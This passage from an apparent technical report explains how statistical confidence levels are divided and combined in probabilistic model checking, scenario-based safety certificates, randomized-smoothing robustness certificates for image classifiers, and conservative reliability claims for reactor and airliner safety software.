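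Their program tries an action n times and counts how often each result occurs. For each result, it subtracts a margin from the observed share to get a lower limit on the true probability. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

c = √( ln(1/δ_T) / (2n) ),

where δ_T is the part of δ that this transition receives. The lower limits add up to less than 1, and the program assigns the missing probability pessimistically. To find the lowest possible chance of reaching a goal, it assumes that the missing part never reaches the goal. To find the highest, it assumes that all of it does.

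In one of their examples, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability 50% each. After five tries, one has reached the goal and four the dead end. With δ_T = 10%, the margin is 0.48, so the lower limits are 0 for the goal and 0.32 for the dead end. The chance of reaching the goal is therefore at most 68%. After 500 tries, the margin is below 0.05 and the interval is roughly 45% to 55%.

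Small margins of error in single-step probabilities can leave a wide interval for the whole run. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 1%, fails with probability 1%, and otherwise leads to another attempt. The chance of eventual success is 50%. If both probabilities are known only to within half a percentage point, that chance could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

### The union bound

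The final interval is correct if every lower limit is correct. If A_i is the event that limit i is false, the union bound is

P(A_1 or A_2 or … or A_m) ≤ P(A_1) + P(A_2) + … + P(A_m).

To prove it, let K be the number of false limits. The average of K is the sum on the right, because averages add whether or not the events are independent. K is never negative and is at least 1 whenever any limit is false, so the probability that any limit is false is at most the average of K.

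An engineer who wants a total δ of 5% for 1,000 transitions can give each one a δ of 0.005%. If each interval had 95% confidence instead, about 50 of the 1,000 would miss the true transition probability on average.

The number of samples for a two-sided Hoeffding interval grows in proportion to ln(2/δ). Cutting δ from 5% to 0.005% raises this logarithm from 3.69 to 10.60, so each transition needs about 2.9 times as many samples, or 52,984 instead of 18,445 for a margin of 1%. With the one-sided limits that Ashok and colleagues use, each transition needs 3.3 times as many. If the 5% is split evenly across a million transitions, each needs only 4.7 times as many samples as a single two-sided interval at 5%, although there are also more transitions to sample.

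Dividing the 5% among 1,000 limits is slightly stricter than necessary when the errors are independent, because the chance of at least one error is then 4.88%. When no two errors can occur together, the chance is the full 5%. For example, if an action has two results, their lower limits cannot both be too high, because the same tries cannot produce too many of both.

If all the limits on the transitions hold, the calculated bounds are valid for every strategy at once, so an engineer can choose the best one afterwards without dividing δ among the strategies. Testing each strategy separately would require dividing δ by the number of strategies, which is about a million for twenty states with two actions each.

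### Transitions nobody has seen

The program also has to allow for results that have not yet occurred. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it shows heads. The chance of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads has a positive probability and 0 otherwise, and we cannot tell which is true from any finite series of tails.

Ashok and colleagues therefore assume a known lower bound, p_min, on the probability of every transition that can occur. An action then has at most 1/p_min possible outcomes, and the probability that n tries all miss a given outcome is at most (1 − p_min)^n, as in the clean-run test.

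For example, suppose 500 actions have two results each and p_min = 5%. The program doesn't know that there are only two results, so it allows for 20 per action, or 10,000 in all, and gives each a 0.0005% chance of error. The one-sided limits then need 23% more samples than if the program split the same total chance of error among the 1,000 actual results. It takes 238 tries to conclude that an action has no further result.

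The researchers tested the method for 30 minutes on each of 16 problems. When the program was given the number of possible results of each action, the final interval was narrower than one percentage point in 15 cases. When it was given only p_min, the interval was narrower than ten percentage points in six cases, and in five it still ran from 0 to 1. Kueffner and colleagues later reported that the original program did not distribute the confidence properly, so some of these intervals may be too narrow.

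### Updating the analysis as data arrive

If the interval is too wide, the program collects more samples and recalculates it. Each recalculation is another chance of error, as in simulation tools that stop once an interval looks narrow. Ashok and colleagues therefore use δ/2 in the first round and halve it in each later round. Kueffner and colleagues found that six later methods of the same kind use the full δ in every round, which invalidates their proofs.

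If the rounds don't grow, halving δ each round keeps the margin from shrinking below a fixed limit. After i rounds of b samples each, the margin is at least √(i ln 2 / (2ib)), and i cancels. With 100 samples per round, the margin therefore never falls below 5.9 percentage points. Ashok and colleagues used 10,000 simulations in every round of their experiments, so for a transition from a state visited once per simulation, the margin can't fall below 0.6 points. Doubling the size of each round avoids this limit.

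Confidence sequences, whose intervals all hold at once with probability 1 − δ, replace the separate rounds. Kueffner and colleagues build some of these sequences from bets. For each candidate failure probability q, an imaginary gambler starts with one euro and bets on each test at odds that are fair if q is the true value. If q is true, the gambler's average capital stays at one euro, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ euros is at most δ. With δ = 5%, the tester rules out every q whose gambler has reached 20 euros.

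In one version, the gambler's bets follow the failure rate seen so far, starting from a uniform prior. After n tests without a failure, the capital against q is

1 / ( (n + 1)(1 − q)^n ).

Reaching 20 euros against q = 1% takes 984 clean tests, compared with 299 for a test of fixed length, but the tester can stop at any time. If one test fails, the tester can continue, and 1,262 tests with one failure support the 1% bound. With a fixed plan, 473 tests with one failure are enough, but the tester must have allowed for that failure in advance.

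### What confidence sequences save

In June 2026, Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 16 models by the number of samples each needed to reach the required precision. A score of 4 means a method needed, on average, four times as many samples as the best method for each model. They counted a run that timed out as twice the worst result, so the scores are approximate.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
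| Confidence sequence that tests the next step's average value directly | 1.3 |
| Clopper-Pearson, δ divided among actions, then halved at each check | 1.6 |
| Hoeffding, δ divided among actions, then halved at each check | 2.7 |
| Hoeffding, δ halved at each round, then divided within the round | 22 |
| The 2019 method, reimplemented | 50 |

The direct test scored best partly because it works with all the results of an action together instead of estimating each transition separately. The engineer therefore divides δ only among the actions.

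The paper's overall 50-fold saving comes from comparing the 2019 method with the best method for each model. Comparing the 2019 method with the direct test alone gives a saving of 50/1.3, or about 38-fold.

Much of the improvement does not depend on confidence sequences. The two Hoeffding methods in the table both halve δ, yet one needs about eight times as many samples as the other. The one that needs fewer updates its estimates separately for each action, so it can direct new samples to the parts of the model that matter. Clopper and Pearson's interval with a plain union bound comes within about a quarter of the best score. An engineer who already has a program that uses Hoeffding's inequality would gain most from updating the estimates separately for each action and replacing the inequality, and only a little more from the betting construction.

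### Adding margins and doubts

If a learned model is too large for an exact calculation, the engineer can simulate it instead. Suppose the model's failure probability is within 2 percentage points of the real system's with 97% confidence, and the simulation's estimate is within 1 point of the model's with 98% confidence. The estimate is then within 3 points of the real system's failure probability with at least 95% confidence. If both statements hold, the errors add up to at most 3 points, and by the union bound the chance that either is false is at most 3% + 2% = 5%.

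The learning and simulation guarantees need not be independent, but the simulation guarantee must hold for whichever model the learning step produced. Running new simulations on that model ensures this. The margin of error from learning adds to the upper bound on the failure rate. With a margin of 2 percentage points, if the simulation shows that the model fails in at most 1% of runs, the real system may fail in up to 3%.

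Combining guarantees of different kinds needs more care. Chi and colleagues study models whose transition probabilities depend on unknown parameters. In the cloud service, these are the chance of admission p, between 0.2 and 0.9, and the chance q that a repair works, between 0.2 and 0.8. The program draws random values of p and q, calculates the chance of success for each pair, and fits a simple polynomial to the results, choosing the one that needs the smallest margin λ to cover all the sampled pairs.

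This is a scenario problem, so with confidence 1 − η the polynomial is within λ of the true value for all but a share ε of parameter values. Here η plays the part of δ, and ε is a share of parameter values rather than of requests. For ε = η = 5%, a linear formula needs 280 samples. For an operator who always repairs, one sample gave

−0.375 + 0.821p + 0.599q, with λ = 0.090.

At p = 0.7 and q = 0.4 the formula gives 0.439, and the true value is 0.397. The formula and its margin λ both depend on the random sample, and another sample gave a slightly different formula with λ = 0.098. Using a quadratic formula, which needs 400 samples, lowered λ to 0.034.

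Chi and colleagues also combine their method with statistical model checking, for systems whose internal structure is unknown. Suppose a simulation estimates each sampled value to within 0.01, with a 0.1% chance of a larger error, and the fitted formula is within 0.09 of the simulated values. The formula is then within 0.09 of the simulated value in all but 5% of scenarios, where a scenario is a parameter value and the simulation run for it. Adding the errors and the failure rates shows that the formula is within 0.10 of the true value for all but 5.1% of parameter values.

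The margins add as before, but the chance that a simulation's estimate falls outside its margin adds to ε and leaves the 95% confidence unchanged. Each new parameter value would have its own simulation, so a bad estimate would affect only that value. With Okamoto's formula, each simulation takes 38,005 runs, so the 280 sampled pairs take about 10.6 million.

### Guarantees with three levels

For every choice of p and q, a request to the cloud service succeeds only with some probability. To check whether the operator's best chance of success stays below 90%, Chi and colleagues draw 200 parameter values. The highest chance they find is 85.6%, and the true maximum is 85.9%. They conclude with 95% confidence that, for at least 95% of parameter values, a request succeeds with a probability below 90%, so their guarantee contains three probabilities. Because the only variable is the highest chance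 of success, the exact scenario formula needs only 59 parameter values, as in the reactor rule.

This is cheap because the computer calculates the innermost probability exactly for each parameter value. It is harder when that probability is also unknown. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, consider a system with unknown dynamics and random disturbances, and ask whether it will still be in a safe set of states after one step. Their guarantee is

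P_S( certificate issued ⇒ P_x( P_d(next state is safe) ≥ 1 − α₂ ) ≥ 1 − α₁ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

P_d is the probability over the disturbance in the next step, P_x is the share of states in the safe set, and P_S is the probability over the samples. With α₁ = α₂ = 5%, the next step is safe with a probability of at least 95% from at least 95% of states.

The program observes N random states and the state that follows each one. It then looks for a barrier function, which is negative outside the safe set and at least zero inside it. At each sampled step, the function's value must not fall below a fixed fraction of its previous value. A step that meets this condition cannot leave the safe set. The program issues a certificate only if one function meets the condition at every sampled step.

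The scenario theorem gives a bound α on the chance that a random state and a random disturbance together violate the condition. This chance is an average over states, and a few very dangerous states could account for all of it. Markov's inequality limits how many there can be. If a share s of states each have a violation probability above α₂, they alone contribute more than s × α₂ to the average. The average is at most α, so s is below α/α₂. To make this share at most α₁, the program needs

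α = α₁ × α₂.

With both at 5%, α is 0.25%. The sample size is

N ≥ (2/(α₁α₂)) × (ln(1/δ) + m + 1),

where m is the number of coefficients in the barrier function. For m = 4 and δ = one in a million, this is 800 × 18.82, or 15,053 samples. A bound of 5% on the average violation probability would take only 753. The extra level multiplies the sample by 1/α₂, in this case 20.

The same 15,053 samples support other pairs of bounds whose product is 0.25%, with no loss of confidence. For example, at most 1% of states have a violation probability above 25%, and at most 25% of states have one above 1%.

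### Several disturbances for each state

If the engineer can restart the system from the same state, they can observe several steps from it. Wu and colleagues use 3,764 states with 45 disturbances each to get roughly the same 5% and 5%. This takes a quarter as many states but 11 times as many observed steps, 169,380 in all.

Hoeffding's inequality causes most of that increase, and a direct calculation avoids it. With 3,764 states, the chance that a random state has any violation among its M disturbances is at most 1%. By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of states have more than a 20% chance of such a violation. Every other state passes all M disturbances with a probability of at least 80%, so it passes a single disturbance with a probability of at least 0.8^(1/M). For M = 5 this bound is 95.6%, which meets the requirement with 18,820 steps. With all 45 disturbances the bound is 99.5%.

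### Reused samples and repeated steps

Nested guarantees make it easy to use the same evidence twice by mistake. Wu and colleagues correct a 2020 theorem on continuous-time systems by Bai Xue (one of their own co-authors) and others. The 2020 work applied the scenario theorem once to the states and once to the times, using the same sampled times in both. The inner guarantee needs samples independent of the function it tests, but the sampled times had already been used to choose that function. Wu and colleagues raise a related objection to a 2025 method by Nazeri, Badings and co-workers for designing controllers from data, because it reuses the same confidence level at several stages without dividing δ among them.

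They propose applying their one-step guarantee again at every step while the system runs. The confidence stays the same because one certificate covers all the steps, but the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls each time. If each of twenty steps starts from a state with a 95% chance of a safe next step, the guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout is only 36%.

The 5% of states without this protection are a further problem. Wu and colleagues measure them by volume, counting every state in the safe set equally. They argue that safety depends on where the system is and not on how often it goes there. This is true of a single state, but an operator needs to know how often the system will be in a dangerous one. If the system tends to settle in a small region, that whole region could lie within the unprotected 5%, and the certificate would still be valid.

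## Robustness certificates for image classifiers: one confidence level per input

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "hummingbird". An attacker can often change the classifier's answer with alterations too small for people to notice. A robustness certificate for a picture is a radius within which no alteration can change the answer. Each picture gets its own certificate with its own δ, whereas the one-step certificate in the previous section covered a whole set of states with one δ.

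Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's answers over random noise. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the certified radius that most later work uses.

### From votes to a radius

The computer makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the classifier on all of them. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that would win the most votes among an unlimited number of copies. Let p_A be the winner's share of the votes and p_B the runner-up's. The answer then stays the same for every alteration shorter than

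R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. An alteration of length 1 can change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or ten pixels by 80.

The runner-up's share is at most 1 − p_A. Putting this in its place gives the simpler formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

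An alteration of length d moves the centre of the noise by d. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to the alteration, and the winner's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). With σ = 0.5 and a share of 90%, an alteration of length 0.3 lowers the share to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, at which point another class could win. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it works for neural networks of any size. A particular network may withstand alterations longer than R, but nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

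p_A can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then count the votes for that class among 100,000 fresh copies. They replace p_A with a Clopper-Pearson lower bound at 99.9% confidence. If the bound is one half or less, the program issues no certificate. Their α, here 0.1%, is what this report calls δ. They use δ for the alteration.

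If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the class, the lower bound is 89.7%, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.632. An unlimited number of copies with the same share would give a radius of 0.641.

### What each probability covers

The 89.7% is a probability over the noise, so it describes how the classifier behaves on noisy versions of one picture. An attacker doesn't draw alterations from that noise distribution.

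The 0.1% is the chance that the 100,000 copies gave a lower bound above the true share, not the fraction of attacks that succeed. If the bound is correct, no alteration inside the radius changes the smoothed classifier's answer, however cleverly an attacker chooses it. If the bound is too high, an attacker who searches may find an alteration inside the radius that always changes the answer.

Large overstatements are much less likely than 0.1%. When the true share is 90%, the chance that the lower bound exceeds 90.1% is less than one in 50,000, and a bound of 90.1% would lengthen the radius only from 0.641 to 0.644.

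The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, whose answer depends on an unlimited number of noisy copies, so a computer has to estimate that answer in use too. Cohen and colleagues use a separate procedure that returns the leading class if its lead is clear and otherwise abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's is at most 0.1%. This chance recurs with fresh noise at each use, whereas an unsound certificate stays unsound. The certificate also does not prevent an attacker from staying inside the radius and pushing the vote so close to a tie that the procedure often abstains.

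### The cap on the radius

If every noisy copy gets the same answer, the true radius could be infinite, but the clean-run formula only shows that the share is at least δ^(1/N), where N is the number of copies. For N = 100,000 and δ = 0.1%, this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ, the largest that any picture can be certified for with these values of N and δ.

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on the share, δ = 0.1% | Largest possible radius |
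|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues write that a radius of 4σ takes roughly 100,000 copies, which is a rounded figure. The formula gives about 218,000.

The cap limited their results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With σ = 0.5, they certified 29% of pictures at a radius of 1.5 and none at 2.0, because the cap is 1.91. Doubling the noise to σ = 1 raised the cap to 3.81, so they could certify 19% at a radius of 2.0. But stronger noise hides more of the picture, and ordinary accuracy fell from 57% to 44%.

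Raising the confidence has a much smaller effect. With 100,000 copies, lowering δ from 0.1% to one in a billion reduces the cap from 3.81σ to 3.53σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that the share of pictures they could certify depended little on δ.

### Ten thousand certificates

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, has a test set of 10,000 pictures. If δ is 0.1% for each picture, the program issues at most 10 false certificates on average. If it draws separate noise for each picture, the total number of false certificates is at most 15 with 95% confidence. The chance of at least one false certificate could be almost 100%.

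The actual number is probably lower. The radius is calculated for the worst possible classifier, so an overstated bound on the share does not always mean that an alteration inside the radius succeeds. Pictures with a true share above 0.99993 also cannot get an overstated bound.

These limits depend on the number of pictures tested, not the number certified. If a poor classifier received only 100 certificates from 10,000 pictures, up to 10 of them, or one in ten, could be false on average.

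Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right with a certificate of at least a given radius. Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" because they count the false certificates too. They give a correction for this. If Y of m pictures pass, then with confidence 1 − ρ the true certified accuracy on those m pictures is at least

(1/(1 − δ)) × ( Y/m − δ − √(2δ(1 − δ) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) ).

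On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, 61% of the pictures passed at a radius of 0.25. With ρ = 0.1%, the formula gives 60.8%. The ImageNet test used only 500 pictures, of which 49% passed at a radius of 0.5, and the formula gives 48.0%. The paper treats the difference as negligible and reports the uncorrected figures.

The corrected figure still describes only the tested pictures. Estimating the rate for new pictures from the same source means treating the 500 as a sample. If that sample is random, Clopper and Pearson's lower bound for 245 successes in 500 is about 45% at 95% confidence. Allowing for possible false certificates lowers the bound by another 0.1 percentage points. The small number of pictures therefore adds far more uncertainty than the noise, which was sampled 100,000 times per picture.

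A user who needs every certificate to be true at once can apply the union bound instead. For 10,000 pictures and a total δ of 5%, each certificate gets δ = 0.0005%. This makes the claim much stronger and lowers the cap only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.67σ.

### Using fewer copies

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on a graphics processor to certify one ImageNet picture using 100,000 noisy copies. For pictures that are not clear-cut, most of those copies add little. When 90% of the copies agree, 1,000 copies give a lower bound of 86.7% and a radius of 1.11σ, while 100,000 copies give a radius of 1.26σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives approximate formulas for how much the radius shrinks with fewer copies.

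A user who only wants to know whether the radius reaches a chosen value can stop even earlier. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence sequences built from bets, as in model checking. Its method needed 531 copies on average to decide whether a CIFAR-10 picture was robust at a radius of 0.5, against 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. At a radius of 2, it needed 2,130 instead of 4,623. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies confidence sequences to classifiers that output a score for each class instead of a vote.

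Two methods from 2026 reduce computation far more, but they change the guarantee. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the winner's vote share from the clean picture. It compares these predictions with sampled lower bounds on a calibration set, chooses an offset by conformal prediction, and subtracts it from every later prediction. A new picture then needs one pass through the second network instead of 10,000 noisy copies, and certified accuracy fell by at most 0.84 percentage points on four collections of pictures. Preparing the second network takes as much computation as certifying 50,000 to 100,000 pictures in the ordinary way. Compared with methods that stop early, *RRISE* reduces total computation only after about 200,000 pictures.

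All the methods in this comparison had an error rate of 25%, not 0.1%. Park and colleagues also tested stricter levels, down to 1%. At every level, the guarantee is an average over pictures and calibration samples. With ordinary smoothing, a second run with fresh noise would probably correct an overstated share. The second network gives the same answer every time it sees a picture, so if it overstates the share, running it again produces the same false certificate.

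Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, keep the votes for choosing the class but replace the certificate with a quick check. The check adds noise to the picture once and approves the answer if the classifier's score is above a threshold. They set the threshold using 200 to 500 pictures that they had also certified in the ordinary way. The guarantee is that, averaged over pictures, an attack both changes the answer and gets approval at most 5% of the time.

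On ImageNet, with a radius of 0.14, this reduced the number of noisy copies from 2,000 to 51, 50 of which are used to choose the class. The quick check approved 56% of pictures, while the ordinary method certified 70%. Running the ordinary method as well on every picture that the quick check rejected raised the share certified to 72%, but it also raised the average number of copies to 829. The gap between the quick check and the ordinary method grew with the radius. At 0.5 the figures were 29% and 55%, and at 0.75 the quick check could approve nothing.

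| Method | Network passes per picture | What the error rate averages over | False certificates allowed per 10,000 pictures, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,100 | noise, for each picture separately | 10 |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | 51 | pictures, calibration samples and noise | 500 |
| Park and colleagues, main comparison | 1 | pictures and calibration samples | 2,500 |

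When the ordinary certificates used for calibration have their own 0.1% chance of error, Zargarbashi and colleagues add it to the 5%, so the 500 becomes 510. The measured rate in one of their experiments was 5.79%, which is possible because the 5% is an average over calibrations. They suggest using the method where such errors are tolerable, for example to audit large collections of data or to decide which inputs need the certificate that takes more computation.

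### Errors that δ does not cover

The 99.9% confidence covers only the random draw of noisy copies. As with reactor codes, more runs do not correct a systematic error.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, found such an error in systems that discard some noisy copies, for example those on which the classifier is unsure. If a system discards 90% of the copies and the classifier gives 90% of the rest the same label, that label has only 9% of all copies. The radius formula must use the label's share of all copies, because the share that survives the filter changes with the picture.

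In their example, the "picture" is a single number and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which count as votes for class 0, and above 1, which count as votes for class 1. For a picture at −0.1, class 0 has 57.6% of the surviving votes, and the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Using shares of all copies instead, 18.4% for class 0 and 13.6% for class 1, gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

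Their corrected procedure keeps the filter but divides each vote count by the total number of copies. It needs several lower and upper bounds for each picture, so it divides δ among them. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) similarly divides δ among all the classes to get valid bounds on several vote shares.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid most of the noisy copies by treating part of the network as linear near the picture, approximating the distribution of its outputs under noise, and drawing samples from the approximation. The method was up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. They then apply a Clopper-Pearson bound and describe the result as a formal guarantee, but the bound covers only the samples drawn from the approximation. If the approximation gives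 the winning class too large a share, the certificate can be false however small δ is.

Rounding can also invalidate a certificate, because the proof assumes exact numbers and computers store a limited number of digits. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a case in which the standard method certified a radius of 1.26, although an alteration of length 0.8 changed the answer. Their corrected method is almost as fast and gave very similar certificates for the image classifiers they tested.

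## Reactor protection software: turning the two numbers into one

Engineers who assess a whole nuclear plant estimate how often an accident will start and multiply by the probability that the safety systems then fail. They need one failure probability for each system, so they have to combine the bound on its failure rate with the confidence in that bound. A robustness certificate can report its radius and confidence separately, because users rarely feed both into a larger calculation.

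### The claim for Sizewell B

British engineers and regulators faced this problem in the early 1990s while licensing the Sizewell B reactor. The plant has a primary protection system that relies on software and a simpler secondary system built from hardware. The reactor is protected if either one works. A demand is an occasion on which the plant needs protection.

The software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, experts examined how the software had been produced, test results and static analysis, which examines a program without running it. They could not agree that this evidence supported the claim with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be good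 enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the secondary system, and the regulators accepted the software on that basis. After the reactor was licensed, extensive testing on representative demands supported the figure of one in 1,000 with high confidence.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives targets of one in 10,000 for the secondary system and one in 1,000 for the software. These are probably the final targets, not the original ones.

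At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people were reasonably confident in a bound of one in 10,000, so the more cautious claim of one in 1,000 could be treated as true. In 2011 Bishop and colleagues asked when this is justified. If an assessor is 99% confident in a claim, the plant calculation must still account for the other 1%. Standards gave little help. A study group chaired by one of the 2011 team discussed a principle that assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", to complement the British rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators had not adopted the principle by 2011.

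### The worst case for a single belief

Suppose an expert believes, with confidence 1 − x, that the failure probability is at most y. Here y corresponds to ε, and x is the expert's doubt that this particular system meets the bound. Most experts find it hard to go further and say how likely each possible failure probability is.

The probability that the system fails on the next demand is the average failure probability over everything the expert thinks possible. To find the highest average that fits the stated belief, put each share of the belief at the worst value allowed. The share 1 − x can be no higher than y, so it goes to y. The share x can be anywhere above y, so it goes to 1, which means that the system always fails. The average is

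(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) was the first paper to give this bound. The expert can use it as the failure probability in a plant calculation, because no belief consistent with the stated one gives a higher probability of failure on the next demand.

To claim one in 1,000 from a belief in one in 10,000, the expert needs

x = (0.001 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0001) = 0.0009,

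or 99.91% confidence. An expert who is only 99% confident in one in 10,000 gets 1.01%, which is ten times too high. Being "reasonably confident" in the stronger claim is therefore not enough to treat the weaker one as certain.

The result can never be smaller than x, and in practice x is usually much larger than y. For an expert with 99% confidence, lowering the claimed failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million only lowers the result from 1.01% to 1.00%. Even an expert who is 99.9% sure that the software is perfect, but can say nothing about how often it fails if it isn't, has to accept one failure in 1,000.

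Control engineers who design from sampled scenarios can cut δ to one in a billion by drawing more samples. An expert's doubt about the quality of a development process is harder to reduce. For a required failure rate of one in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues think it unlikely that real experts would ever express that much confidence, or that others would believe them if they did.

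### What failure-free operation adds

The bound improves quickly once the system has handled some demands without failing. A system with failure probability p gets through n demands with probability (1 − p)^n, so Bayes' rule weights the expert's belief in each value of p by that factor. After one success, p can no longer be 1, so the doubt x has to move from p = 1 to some lower value z.

The worst z is high enough to matter but low enough for the system to have survived this long. Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst case still has only two values, y and z, and that the bound is the highest value, over all z, of

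( (1 − x)(1 − y)^n y + x(1 − z)^n z ) / ( (1 − x)(1 − y)^n + x(1 − z)^n ).

With 99% prior confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.05%, followed by 50 failure-free demands, the worst z is about 2%. A system with that failure probability would survive 50 demands with probability 36%, so the doubt falls from 1% to just under 0.4%, and the bound is 0.057%. The table gives their results for the same 0.05% claim at three levels of prior confidence.

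| Failure-free demands | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.05% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 2.68% | 1.33% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.23% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.128% | 0.088% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.052% | 0.050% |

After a few dozen demands, the doubt adds roughly 0.37x/n to y.

On their own, fifty clean tests are weak evidence, and the clean-run formula gives a bound of 5.8% at 95% confidence. The bound of 0.057% is a hundred times lower because the expert already strongly believed the failure rate was low, and the tests were needed only to rule out the worst alternatives. If only 90% confidence was justified instead of 99%, the 0.057% bound would more than double. The prior confidence must also come from evidence other than the 50 demands, because otherwise the same evidence would be counted twice.

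The bound never falls below y, however many demands the system handles. Bishop and colleagues agree that this is too cautious, since most people would take a very long failure-free record as a sign of a very low failure probability. The bound stays at y because the worst case moves all the belief below y to y itself. The expert could state a second, lower claim with its own confidence, but people are poor at estimating such extreme probabilities.

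The expert could instead give a probability that the software has no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this easier, because a simple function, a simple design and formal verification are all reasons to believe that the designers made no mistakes. If the expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.05%, including a 50% chance that the software is fault-free, 1,000 failure-free demands lower the bound to about 0.019%. If the chance that it is fault-free is 90%, the bound is about 0.003%.

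### Fallback claims

Few people think that a system will always fail if the main safety claim is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, therefore replace the 1 in the formula with a fallback q, a weaker ceiling that holds even if the main claim is false. The bound becomes

(1 − x) × y + x × q.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, applies this to airliners. Suppose that 90% of new, properly certified models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, but the other 10% prove much worse, at one in 100. Someone who boards a newly certified model, knowing nothing else about it, accepts a risk of up to

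0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or one in 1,000. That is 10,000 times the certified figure, and almost all of it comes from the models that were wrongly certified. The numbers are illustrative. In a similar example by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, with 90% confidence in one in a million and no fallback, the bound for the first flight is about one in ten.

In early operation, a better fallback lowers the bound far more than a better main claim does. With 99% confidence in a main claim of one in a billion and a fallback of one in 1,000, the bound is about one in 100,000. Improving the main claim to one in a trillion would barely change the bound, whereas improving the fallback to one in 10,000 would make it ten times lower. Strigini uses this to explain why regulators like to see evidence for weaker claims, even though that evidence would be superfluous if the main claim were certain.

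A fallback helps only at first. A 1% fallback stops helping after about 100 accident-free flights, because by then the worst value z has fallen to about 1%. After that, only more operating experience lowers the bound, which can take a long time. Without a fallback, someone who is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000 needs about 1,000 accident-free demands to reach a bound of one in 10,000.

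Fallbacks can be wrong too. Suppose that the airliner's fallback is one in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that this is also false and the aircraft is certain to crash. The bound is then 10% × (99% × 0.0001 + 1% × 1), or about one in 1,000 again, mostly because of the 0.1% chance that both claims are wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommend a chain of fallbacks, each weaker than the last but held with more confidence. Their 2025 paper, *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, reports that even modest fallbacks can improve the bound in early operation.

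A system with two protection channels, like Sizewell B's, fails only when both channels fail, so it cannot fail more often than its better channel. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) describes engineers who needed a two-channel system to fail at most once in a million demands. They claimed a failure rate of one in 10,000 for one channel and one in 100 for the other, and multiplied the two. Multiplying works only if the channels fail together no more often than they would by chance. In experiments, separately written programs often failed together more than that, probably because some demands are hard for every programmer.

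An assessor with a 10% doubt about this assumption gets

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.0000109,

which is eleven times the requirement. Failure-free operation helps here as well. For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, the same 10% doubt gives a bound of about one in 10,000, and 2,000 demands without a system failure reduce it to one in 48,000. The calculation treats the failure probabilities of the two channels as known.

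### Doubt in a claim and δ in a test

In the formula, x is the probability that this particular system is worse than claimed. In a clean-run test, δ is an upper limit on how often a system worse than the ceiling would pass. Salako and Zhao define the two side by side, and an engineer who substitutes δ for x confuses them.

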